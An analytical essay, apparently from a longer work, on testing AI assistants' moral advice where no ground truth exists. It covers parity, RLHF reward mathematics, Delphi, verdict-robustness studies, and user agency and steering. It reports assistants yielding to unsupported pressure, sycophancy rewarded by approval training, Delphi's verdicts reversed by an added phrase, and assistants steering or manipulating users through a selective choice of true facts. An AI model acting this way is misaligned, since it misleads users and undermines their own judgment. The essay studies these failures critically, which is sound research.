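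Many people who condemn slavery without hesitation disagree with each other about closely related questions, such as whether governments owe reparations to the descendants of enslaved people, or whether forced labour in prisons is a form of slavery. A developer therefore can't infer accepted answers to these questions from the accepted answer about slavery.

### Two verdicts that conflict

A tester can sometimes show that an assistant has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose the person in the dispute over a sister's wedding asks "Was I wrong to skip work?" in two separate conversations with identical details, and the assistant replies "Yes, you were wrong" in the first and "No, you did nothing wrong" in the second. The replies contradict each other, so they cannot both be true, whether or not skipping work was wrong.

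The two verdicts conflict even if moral realism is false. A relativist can accept both only if each is relative to a different standard, and two identical conversations give the assistant no reason to switch standards. An expressivist can say that blaming someone for an act clashes with refusing to blame them for it, just as two desires clash when nobody could satisfy both. Even error theorists, who think nothing is wrong, agree that an act cannot be both wrong and not wrong.

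Checking whether an assistant gives consistent verdicts detects only some mistakes. An assistant that defended slavery every time would pass. Different verdicts might also both be right if they concern different situations, such as when the user mentions in only one conversation that skipping work had left a colleague alone with an emergency.

Conflicting recommendations are harder to assess than conflicting verdicts. An assistant that advises a user on Monday to become a lawyer and on Tuesday to become a philosopher contradicts itself if it says each time that its choice is the better career. But if neither career is better, the user might reasonably follow either piece of advice.

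### Careers on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two comparable options can be on a par, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good either. People usually assume that better, worse and equally good are the only possibilities.

Her argument begins with a career in corporate law and a career in philosophy, described so that neither is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was. If the two original careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would also be better than the career in philosophy. But it does not seem to be, since $1,000 is too small a difference to decide between two such different lives. So the original careers were not equally good, even though neither was better.

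Chang argues that ignorance doesn't always explain why we judge neither of two options better. One of her examples is a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A person might judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. They already know how the drinks taste to them, so ignorance can't explain the judgment. Careers are a harder case because hardly anyone has lived both lives. A sceptic could accept the point about drinks and still hold that one career is better and we just can't tell which. Chang replies that even in complicated cases, people can have positive evidence that neither option is better. In her example, a hiring committee studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent.

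Many philosophers would infer that the two careers cannot be compared at all. Chang argues against this inference with the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. She supposes that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She imagines a long line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and with the next, all the way to Michelangelo.

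Arguments built from many small steps are risky. Similar reasoning would lead us to conclude that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because a man with no hair is bald and one more hair never stops a bald man from being bald. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's reasoning exploits vagueness in the word "comparable" in the same way. Chang anticipated an objection from vagueness, but Elson thinks her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. If he is right, the argument does not show that any hard choices are cases of parity, though some might still be.

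*Modeling parity and incomparability* (Rabinowicz, 2007) develops an approach suggested by Joshua Gert that is easier to apply to advice. This approach treats a comparison of value as a claim about which preferences are reasonable. Two careers are equally good if a person ought to be indifferent between them, and on a par if it would be reasonable to prefer either one.

Suppose careers in law and philosophy are on a par for a particular user. Then there is a fact about how they compare, and an assistant that says "Law is the better career for you" is wrong. An answer key that listed one career as correct would also be wrong, since it would penalise a reasonable recommendation of the other. The tester could instead accept either career, or an explanation that the choice is open, but only if they knew the careers were on a par. In practice, parity is hard to tell apart from a case where one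 career is better and nobody can see which. The difference also matters to the user, because someone who merely doesn't know which career is better has a reason to keep gathering information.

If the careers are incomparable instead, there is no fact about which is better, even if many other normative questions have true answers. Realists can accept this. Tersman describes realists who grant that some moral issues have no correct answer, because the values involved cannot be measured against each other, but insist that other issues do have one. However, the issues without a correct answer might not be the ones people fight over most, since one would expect the ablest people in such a dispute to notice and stop taking sides. Still, the metaphysical claim could be true of some normative questions and false of others, so it is a mistake to assert or deny it for all of them.

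### Which claim the alignment concern needs

The concern about normative assistance is that developers have nothing to check the advice against, so an assistant could steer a great many users towards one conclusion without any test showing a mistake. The operational claim is enough to raise this concern, because a developer training an assistant now cannot score its answers against a truth about conscription that nobody can demonstrate, even if that truth exists.

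The metaphysical claim that no normative claim is true would make it harder to state Milli and colleagues' concern that users will lose their agency. Losing agency matters only if people ought to reach conclusions by their own judgment, which is a normative claim and so would not be true either. Steingrüber and Baum find a similar tension in the argument that developers would be wrong to coerce users through an AI system's norms because nobody knows which norms are correct. That argument itself assumes a norm, that coercion needs a justification. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the tension may disappear if people are more certain of some norms than of others, and someone worried about user agency could say the same.

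The epistemic claim helps explain why normative questions may continue to lack accepted answers. Anyone could find out how many red cars are in Lyon by counting them, but economists and generals could study conscription for decades without making the public any less divided over it.

Whether there is a truth also affects what a vote can show. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to pick the correct option as more people vote, provided that they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. As Steingrüber and Baum note, this assumes that there is a correct option. If there isn't one, a vote on conscription shows only what most of the voters think.

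Whether an answer counts as accepted depends on who has to accept it. A religious community might have a settled answer about euthanasia while the rest of the country is divided. A developer who serves both cannot treat the community's answer as ground truth without deciding that the other citizens' views do not count.

The operational claim fails for many normative questions that people might bring to an assistant. Nearly everyone would give the same answer to someone who asks whether they should drive home after six drinks or leave a toddler in a hot car for an hour. The claim also fails when the user has already set the goals and one option serves all of them better. A user who cares only about rent, space and the journey to work should take the flat that is cheaper, larger and nearer.

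Even when a question has no ground truth, as with conscription or the care home, a tester can grade part of an answer. The tester can check whether the assistant misstates the care home's fees or contradicts itself about the father's wishes, but has no accepted answer to whether those wishes should outweigh the daughter's job.

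## How assistants are trained and tested without correct answers

When a program can check the model's answer, as with "What is 17% of £4,200?", training rewards the model for being correct, so a model that gets more reward is right more often. The daughter's question about the care home has no such check, so the score has to come from a proxy, and training makes the assistant better at whatever the proxy measures.

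Developers also use proxies, such as rater approval, for factual questions, where they can find out when a proxy has failed. For example, anyone can redo the sum in a persuasive answer that raters approved and find that the total is wrong. But when raters approve of bad advice about a parent with dementia, a critic can show only that another proxy, such as the judgment of a panel of nurses, gives a different result.

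Researchers who test assistants have the same difficulty. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or online crowd workers.

### What stands in for a correct answer

Preference models use rater approval as a proxy for the quality of a reply. A rater who picks the better of two replies expresses one overall preference, which may reflect the advice, the tone, the length or the rater's own views about family duty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that current methods conflate judgments about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences, and that adding up many people's preferences may not track their welfare or what is normatively acceptable. Raters also judge the reply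 before anyone has acted on it, and they don't have to live with the result. Because people tend to like replies that agree with them, training on approval can reward sycophancy.

A majority verdict is more direct, since people say whether an act was wrong instead of choosing between two replies. Snoswell and colleagues attribute to Talat and colleagues (2022) the objection that crowd workers do not represent everyone the verdicts affect. But even a representative crowd can produce majority verdicts that contradict each other. Suppose three people agree that conscription is justified if and only if citizens owe their country service and the army needs conscripts. Ana accepts both conditions, Ben accepts only the duty, and Carla accepts only the need. Two of the three accept each condition, but two also reject conscription. An assistant that learned each majority verdict would hold that both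 conditions are met and that conscription is still unjustified. Other ways of combining the votes would avoid this contradiction, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that different methods give different results and that developers have no basis for choosing among them.

Experts can correct some of the crowd's mistakes. A specialist in dementia care may notice that the father can still understand the decision and has a right to refuse the move, which most raters would miss. But her training doesn't cover how much a daughter should give up for a parent. The choice of experts can also decide the answer in advance. For example, a panel of Catholic theologians and a panel of utilitarian philosophers would probably disagree about which answers on euthanasia are correct.

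A developer who uses written principles doesn't have to ask people about each case, but someone still has to apply the principles when they conflict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses several test sets, including MoralChoice, which scores actions against ten rules of common morality such as "Do not kill" and "Do not deceive". In 687 of MoralChoice's scenarios, one action is clearly preferable, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. In another 680, both actions break a rule, as when a relative asks for assisted suicide. A developer can rank the rules to settle these cases, but the ranking is itself a value judgment. The model must also interpret words like "harm", as Anthropic's grader must each time it applies the company's constitution.

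Researchers can instead use a rubric to grade the reasoning and not the verdict. For the care home, a response might earn marks for mentioning the father's earlier wishes, asking what the family can afford, and not overstating the risk of a fall. Both siblings' arguments could score well, which is useful when neither conclusion is generally accepted. The rubric's author still decides which considerations earn marks, and a model can learn to mention all of them without weighing any. Researchers graded the quality of the model's reasoning in 27 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, and nearly all of those 27 used human assessors. In none of the 69 did researchers check whether a model's verdict depended on the reasons it gave.

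### How a 60/40 split becomes near unanimity

Rater approval can also fail in a way that has nothing to do with careless or unrepresentative raters. Suppose reply A advises the daughter to move her father, reply B advises her to keep him at home, and 60% of raters prefer A. Developers commonly train preference models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the replies rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ and assumes that

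$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Under this formula, the odds that a rater prefers A are $e^{r_A - r_B}$. Those odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so A's reward exceeds B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

The developer then trains the assistant, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to earn a high average reward. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting probabilities, and a weight β sets how much the penalty counts. If the policy starts at even odds and p is its new probability of giving A, training maximises

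$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}\right]$$

At the best value of p, a slight increase would gain exactly as much reward as it cost in penalty. This happens when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

When β is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.05, so the odds of giving A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7 to 1, and p is about 98.3%. Fewer than 2% of users will get B, even though 40% of raters preferred it.

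*EXACT* (2026) derives the general rule that the best probability for any answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the policy in this example would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. At 0.5 it would give A 69% of the time, and at 0.2, 88%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that with no penalty, the policy would give only the majority's answer. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising average reward, and the penalty only opposes that pressure.

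The 98% figure assumes that there are only two possible replies, that the policy starts out giving each equally often, that the preference model has learned the 60/40 split exactly, and that training finds the best policy. If the policy had initially given A only 10% of the time, it would end up giving A about 86.5% of the time. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that whether the best policy is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting policy and which human answers it is compared with. When it is more concentrated, collecting more ratings may not help, because the gap can come from the objective rather than a shortage of data.

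For a factual question, this sharpening could be an advantage. If A is correct and 60% of raters recognise it, users are better off getting A 98% of the time than 60% of the time. But the same calculation applies to the care home question, where the 40% may have understood the case and hold a different view of what children owe their parents. A 60/40 split produces the same Bradley-Terry reward whether every rater is slightly unsure or the raters form two camps that are each certain.

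*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty, which makes the policy give answers in proportion to the raters' preferences. Its authors say this is needed only for questions without a single correct answer. It would preserve the minority's view across many conversations, but each user would still get one reply, and two daughters with identical fathers could get opposite advice by chance. A reply that sets out both views would avoid this, though raters would have to reward it.

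### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a model on moral verdicts is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations, many of them from crowd workers. Visitors to a public website could type in an act and get a short verdict such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". Some of Delphi's verdicts changed sensibly with context. Its verdict was favorable for helping a friend but not for helping a friend spread fake news.

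Users soon found that Delphi gave racist and sexist verdicts, and that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve of a terrible act it had condemned. Talat and colleagues audited the model and objected both to particular outputs and to the project of automating moral judgment. Part of the trouble was that Delphi had learned to predict what its annotators would say, which is a factual matter, but phrased its predictions as moral verdicts, such as "It's wrong." The Delphi team replied that the model was a research prototype and was not meant to give advice.

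Later work took up some of these problems. ClarifyDelphi, from 2023, asks for missing details before it judges. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information, and they call ClarifyDelphi the clearest example. Jiang and colleagues published a revised account of the original experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and other researchers now use Norm Bank to test general-purpose models. The number of papers in the survey on models' moral competence rose from three in 2021 to 34 in 2024. By then, people could also get moral verdicts from ordinary chatbots, which weren't built to give them.

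### Whether verdicts stay the same

The phrase that reversed Delphi's verdicts suggests a way to test assistants without knowing the correct answers. A tester can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers published three large tests of this kind in 2026.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one language model rewrite each dispute in eleven ways without changing the conflict, and asked four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. Some rewrites made a trivial edit, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases. A third group added a persuasive remark,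 such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing."

They also tested other question formats on a smaller set of disputes. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In the variations, the model explained first, received the same instructions in the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation), or responded freely without those instructions.

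| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one of three identical runs differed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Who narrates the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or set verdicts | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made about as much difference as asking the same question again. Changing the narrator made a much larger difference, even though two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten disputes agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling might still change something that matters, because it can make the narrator seem more distant or less responsible. It is harder to think of a moral reason why moving the instructions without rewording them should change who was at fault.

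The 55% figure needs more caution because another model had to sort the free responses into categories, and many of them gave practical advice without a verdict. Two human annotators agreed on the category for only 66% of a sample of these responses, so some of the changes may come from the sorting. A broader finding is more reliable, because the annotators agreed on 89% when they had to decide only whether a response blamed the narrator. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases under the standard format, but in 9.2% when they answered freely. Testing these models with set verdicts would have made them seem much readier to blame users than they are in an ordinary chat.

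In one of the disputes, changing a single sentence was enough to change some of the models' verdicts. A man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink Earl Grey, since caffeine makes her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. His added confidence might be weak evidence about him, but the new sentence adds no facts about the disagreement over tea.

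Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models respond differently to good and bad pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. Before some questions, they added a note claiming, without giving a reason, that experts or most respondents favoured one option. They counted how often a model abandoned an answer that matched the benchmark's label after a misleading note, and how often it corrected an answer that did not match after a helpful one. If a model can tell good pressure from bad, its ratio of corrections to harmful changes should be well above 1.

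On factual questions, the strongest notes led models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones. The ratio of corrections to harmful changes averaged 1.58 across the nine models. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, and the ratio averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models follow moral pressure whether it pushes them toward right or wrong answers. Asking models to reason briefly before answering raised harmful changes on moral questions to 50.7% and corrections to 51.0%. Telling them to judge independently of outside opinion reduced these rates to 16.3% and 17.2%.

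The moral ratio has a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, which is chance level for two-option questions with balanced labels. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, a note should change its "right" and "wrong" answers at about the same rate. Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguity by keeping only the questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed, but even then the models matched the labels only about 51% of the time. The models may be answering a different question from the one the labels were written for. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. It is much stronger evidence that an unsupported claim about what experts think can change more than a third of their answers, because that finding doesn't depend on the labels.

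The distractor study by Shaw and colleagues draws on psychology, where some experiments have found that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though neither is morally relevant. The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 images, each pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and placed them before moral questions. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs the reader's sleeve outside a train station.

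They report shifts of over 30%, but only Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, shifted that much on MoralChoice's clear-cut scenarios. Its average probability of choosing the rule-following action fell from 96.2% to 66.5% after an unpleasant story, but also to 74.7% after a pleasant one and 75.7% after a neutral one, so most of the drop came from adding any story at all. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, went from 99.8% to 98.8%. On judgments of other people's behaviour from Norm Bank, an unpleasant story raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would answer "It's wrong" from 11.9% to 33.1%. GPT-4.1's probability rose from 29.0% to 32.8%, and to 35.5% after a neutral story. Irrelevant moods therefore seem to be a serious problem for some small models and a minor one for the one large model tested.

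All three studies used models released in 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer assistants. The problem also appeared in models that reason at length before answering. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the format test with four such models, 19.4% of verdicts still changed.

### Testing competence instead of verdicts

A model can give stable verdicts that are still bad. Snoswell and colleagues propose that researchers instead test moral competence, which includes noticing which facts of a case matter, giving good reasons, and recognising when more information is needed. They think existing tests make it far too easy to notice the facts that matter. Nearly all of these tests use short scenarios whose writers have already selected the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model.

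A better test might give an assistant forty messages from the daughter about bus times, her father's prescriptions and the price of the care home. In one of them, she mentions that he cried when he saw the brochure. The tester could see whether the assistant takes notice of this when she asks for help with the application form.

Snoswell and colleagues think a model should be reasonable in its verdicts, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be. They say a reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. They do not expect the adviser to match a single correct answer, because they think no such answer is available for most complex moral problems.

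Each of these standards still requires value judgments from the tester. The tester has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and people who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about whether the opposing view is reasonable. To check that a model treats similar cases alike, the tester must also decide which differences matter. One tester might treat a daughter and a daughter-in-law alike, while another thinks only the daughter owes her father care. Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing each step with what human experts do. This again uses expert judgment as a proxy, though for smaller questions.

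People who disagree about what someone should do can still agree on which facts matter. The siblings reached opposite conclusions about the care home, but both would say that their father's wishes, his safety and the daughter's job are relevant, and both would mark down an assistant that ignored any of them. A tester could therefore check whether an assistant considers these facts without having an accepted answer about what the daughter should do. Some families would consider the daughter's lost sleep irrelevant, though, and agreeing that a fact matters does not settle how much it should count.

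Snoswell and colleagues also hope that developers will train a model to recognise good moral reasoning from collected examples, then use its grades to reward assistants for producing more. Those grades would be another proxy, and an assistant could score well by writing reasons that sound thoughtful but have no effect on its verdict. Kim and Flanigan found something similar when they examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned briefly and then followed a misleading note. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the model had worked the note's conclusion into its reasoning, for example by arguing that staying up late to help a boss is acceptable because it is common.

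Testers can check whether an assistant's stated reasons affect its verdict without agreeing on any moral answer, because this is a factual question. Suppose a daughter asks about her father's care, and the assistant says he should stay at home because he always wanted to die there. Testers can remove that wish from her message and ask again to see whether the verdict changes.

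## How influence differs from accuracy

An assistant's influence on a user is the difference between what the user concludes after asking it and what they would have concluded without it. Its accuracy is how often its claims match the facts, which a tester can check without involving any users. A tester who deletes the father's wish from the daughter's message can learn whether the wish affected the assistant's verdict. To learn whether the verdict affected the daughter, the tester would have to compare her conclusions with and without the assistant.

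Information can be accurate without influencing anyone, as with a reference book that nobody opens, and a false rumour can change thousands of minds. Influence is also harder to measure than accuracy, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant. Researchers can instead assign people at random to use the assistant or do without it, then compare the two groups' answers.

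### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people answer a factual question, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, and 400 would be right on their own but 900 are right with an assistant. The assistant has shifted the share of correct answers by 50 percentage points, and the whole shift is a gain because it is towards the correct answer.

The same people then consider whether their country should have mandatory military service. Alone, 500 would support it and 500 would oppose it. With the assistant, support rises to 800 and opposition falls to 200. This is a shift of 30 percentage points, but without a ground truth nobody can score it as a gain or loss in accuracy.

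Suppose the same 1,000 people had instead used a second assistant that was just as accurate but chose other true considerations. Kraiczy and colleagues mention two that people might raise about conscription: the need to be ready to defend the country and what conscripts give up by serving. If the first assistant emphasised defence, the second might emphasise lost years of study and work, and leave 200 people in favour and 800 against. Both assistants would score the same on an accuracy test, yet at least 600 people would reach a different conclusion depending on which one they used.

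Testers can sometimes assess the accuracy of the beliefs behind part of a shift in opinion. For example, 100 of the new supporters may have believed that the army was twice its real size, and switched sides when the assistant corrected them. They would be better informed, even though nobody can show that their new conclusion is right.

Many people can change their minds while the overall split stays the same. If an assistant turned 300 supporters of conscription into opponents and 300 opponents into supporters, the split would still be 500/500, and comparing splits would show no influence. The total in the factual example could hide harm in the same way. It would still be 900 if the assistant had misled 100 of the people who would have been right alone and corrected all 600 of the others. Questioning people before and after they use the assistant would reveal these switches, but it would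 also count people who would have changed their minds anyway.

### Steering with true statements

An assistant can steer a decision without saying anything false, through its choice of which true considerations to mention. Suppose six true considerations bear on whether the father should move into the care home, three for and three against, and the daughter gives each the same weight. If an answer has room for only three, there are 20 possible answers. One is entirely in favour of the move, one is entirely against it, nine lean two to one in favour, and nine lean two to one against. All 20 are accurate, but none is balanced. With room for four considerations, nine of the 15 possible answers are balanced, and the other six lean three to one in one direction or the other.

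Longer answers therefore help, though not as much as the calculation suggests. Real considerations differ in weight, so an answer with two on each side can still favour one side. An assistant can also steer the user by what it puts first or describes most vividly.

A thought experiment from an online forum on AI alignment describes a much more extreme case. A person has an obedient AI, far more capable than any human, that is waiting for instructions on philosophical matters. The person suspects that it could convince them of several different answers to many philosophical questions, even if it said only what it believed to be true. They have also seen it reason badly. It once told them that ethics is only about minimising suffering, but by "suffering" it meant roughly its training loss, the error score that developers try to reduce when they train a model. The person wants to question it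 further but stops because they fear its next argument will be too persuasive.

If an AI could have convinced someone just as well of a rival answer, their being convinced tells them very little. They could ask the AI to predict what they would conclude if they were cleverer and had more time, and to explain any case where the result depends on where they start. But the prediction and the explanation would come from the same AI. Another proposal is to have the AI simulate thousands of civilisations, then use simple programs to count which philosophical conclusions they reach, so that nobody is exposed to the arguments before seeing the pattern.

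No such AI exists, so the suspicion is a conjecture. Philosophy may also be unusually vulnerable, because experience seldom reveals a bad answer as clearly as a bridge collapse reveals a bad calculation. But the same doubt applies on a smaller scale to the daughter. If one accurate answer has changed her mind, she has reason to see an equally accurate answer for the other side.

### The argument about user agency

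In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli and colleagues conclude that reduced user agency is the central failure on normative questions without ground truth, and that incorrectness is not. With the premises it needs, the argument runs:

1. On some normative questions there is no ground truth, so nobody can show that an assistant's conclusion is incorrect.
2. Assistants still shape what users believe and decide about these questions, often in ways that users cannot see.
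3. An assistant can do this by steering users towards a particular conclusion or by helping them form their own.
4. Users have a strong interest in reaching normative conclusions by their own judgment and for reasons they accept.
5. Steering damages that interest even when everything the assistant says is true.
6. So on these questions the central failure is reduced user agency.

How much the first premise supports the conclusion depends on why there is no ground truth. If there is no fact about conscription, an assistant's verdict on it cannot be incorrect. But the verdict may well be wrong if there is a fact that nobody can demonstrate, and 300 people whom it moved to the wrong side would then hold a false view as well as having lost some agency. A moral realist could still accept the weaker conclusion that developers should concentrate on agency because they cannot detect wrong verdicts.

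The argument also leaves out people other than the user. Suppose the daughter decides, by her own judgment and for reasons she accepts, to lock her father in his bedroom every night. Her agency is intact, but an assistant that helped her reach this decision without mentioning the danger of fire has failed badly. Milli and colleagues could reply that nearly everyone would condemn the plan, so the question has an accepted answer and their argument does not apply. That reply is less convincing when the disagreement is partly about the interests of someone who never asked for advice, as with the father's wish to stay at home.

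The fourth premise relies on an idea of agency that *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, takes from earlier research. Under this idea, an action shows a person's agency only if one of that person's own norms or values drives it. A spasm caused by Parkinson's disease does not meet this condition. A daughter who moves her father out of his home because an assistant made staying there sound reckless has acted, but the value that drove her decision may not have been her own.

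*HumanAgencyBench* tests for steering with simulated users who hold very odd values. A user who cares about palindromes, for example, might have to choose between that value and a conventional benefit such as money. The test records whether the assistant accepts the user's value or steers the user towards the money. This measures steering without deciding which choice is right, but it works only because the user has already stated what matters to them. Someone choosing between art and engineering may be asking for advice because they don't yet know what matters to them.

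### Informing, persuading, steering and manipulating

An assistant informs the daughter if it tells her the fees and the risks of a fall and leaves the conclusion to her. It persuades her if it argues openly that her father should move and gives reasons she can examine and reject. It manipulates her if it bypasses her reasoning, for instance by saying that a loving daughter would not wait for him to break a hip.

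Steering is any influence that pushes users towards a particular conclusion, so it can take any of these forms. A list of true facts steers the daughter if the selection favours the move. Open persuasion also steers her, but she can see it and allow for it. The agency argument is therefore strongest against steering that users cannot see, and much weaker against an assistant that states and explains its view.

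*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that manipulation does not require a manipulative developer. It can result from a badly specified training objective, from personalisation that builds a user's trust, or from a design meant to keep people using the product. Manipulation typically involves hidden influence, though philosophers disagree about whether it must. People can also know that something is influencing them without knowing how.

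Disclosure is only a limited help, because an assistant can also be selective about what it discloses. In the report's example, a fitness assistant truthfully tells users that it aims to improve their health, but not that it also aims to keep them using the app. The report concludes that transparency supports rational persuasion only if it is full and non-selective. An assistant could meet that standard more easily for its own aims than for the facts of a case, since no answer can include everything relevant about the father.

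### Objections and replies

If influence were bad in itself, teachers and friends would do wrong whenever they gave advice. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on people's preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, and that developers should govern it instead of trying to prevent it. A defender of the agency argument can agree, because that argument is about steering, and the size of a shift in preferences does not show whether steering caused it.

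Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people care more about national defence than about individual freedom, but many of them have never thought about what this implies for conscription. An assistant that explained the issue evenly might produce an 800/200 split by helping people apply values they already held. Another assistant might produce the same split by frightening everyone with stories of invasion. Both assistants would have an influence of 30 points. A researcher could try to tell them apart by recording people's values beforehand and checking whether people with different values moved in different directions.

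Influence has to be measured against some baseline, and no baseline is neutral. The 500 people who would have supported conscription without the assistant got their opinion from somewhere, perhaps parents, newspapers or a search engine. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparison with an AI system that does nothing, but they admit that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice. They think developers should be especially cautious where it is hardest to define. Kanwal and Tran add that any system that structures an interaction makes some actions easier than others, so an assistant cannot be neutral either.

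A baseline, however, only has to be a point of comparison. Researchers can also compare two assistants directly, without the inactive system, as with the 800/200 and 200/800 splits. The difference between those splits is real whatever people would have thought on their own. But the objection does mean that leaving users' opinions unchanged isn't enough to conclude that an assistant has treated them well.

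Many users want a recommendation. A daughter who has read about dementia for months may write, "Just tell me what you would do." An assistant that answers with another list of considerations overrides her choice to ask for a recommendation, which she was entitled to make. Respecting her agency seems to require giving one, along with the reasons and values it depends on, so that she can reject it. Her request does not mean that she has agreed to a one-sided selection of facts.

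People may also ask for something in the moment that differs from what they want from an assistant in general. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research that separates the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires they often regret. For example, a user might want to make their own decisions but still ask the assistant what to do late at night. The distinction is useful if it is based on what users have said about themselves, but a developer could also abuse it to ignore any request it thought unwise.

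Choices that change the person making them raise a further difficulty. People who become parents may come to value different things, and they cannot fully know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites Akhlaghi's argument that people have a right to discover who they will become by making such choices themselves, and that even rational persuasion may fail to respect this right. The right seems a more plausible objection to unwanted advice than to advice the user requested. Someone who asks a friend whether to have children has not obviously given up the chance to find out who they will become.

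The last objection is that some influence improves people's judgment. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can be the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, an essay by a co-author of an influential position paper on how AI can reflect a plurality of values, warns that only presenting different views might suggest that nobody can judge between them or give reasons for and against them. An assistant that tells the daughter only that her brother also has a view has not helped her much.

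Milli and colleagues have a reply. They contrast steering with helping users form their own conclusions, and good help can include pointing out a contradiction or a forgotten fact. (Their own remedy has a model consult simulated people from a reference population.) However, better results do not always mean better judgment. On some German motorways, painted lines get closer together before a dangerous stretch. Drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they slow down and drive more safely without having thought about safety. An assistant that used a similar trick to get people to make wise decisions about their parents would improve the decisions without improving their judgment.

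Someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement in judgment. This is easy when an assistant helps the daughter notice a relevant fact. But if it persuades her that she cares too much about her job, whether her judgment has improved depends on how much a job should matter, which is part of what she was trying to decide.

### When an assistant changes the values that judge it

Developers judge assistants partly by people's opinions of their answers, but the answers can influence those opinions. Suppose an assistant tends to favour moving elderly parents into care homes. Users who follow its advice may come to believe that this is what responsible children do. If the developer then asks those users to rate new answers, they will tend to prefer those favouring care homes, and the ratings will seem to confirm a view that the assistant helped to create. The developer may have no other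 way to check answers to a question like this.

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a system's actions with a fixed reward function, but in their model the reward function $R_\theta$ changes with the user's cognitive state $\theta$. This state includes anything that affects how the user evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the world and $\theta$.

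A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Over $H$ steps, a policy $\pi$ influences the user if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

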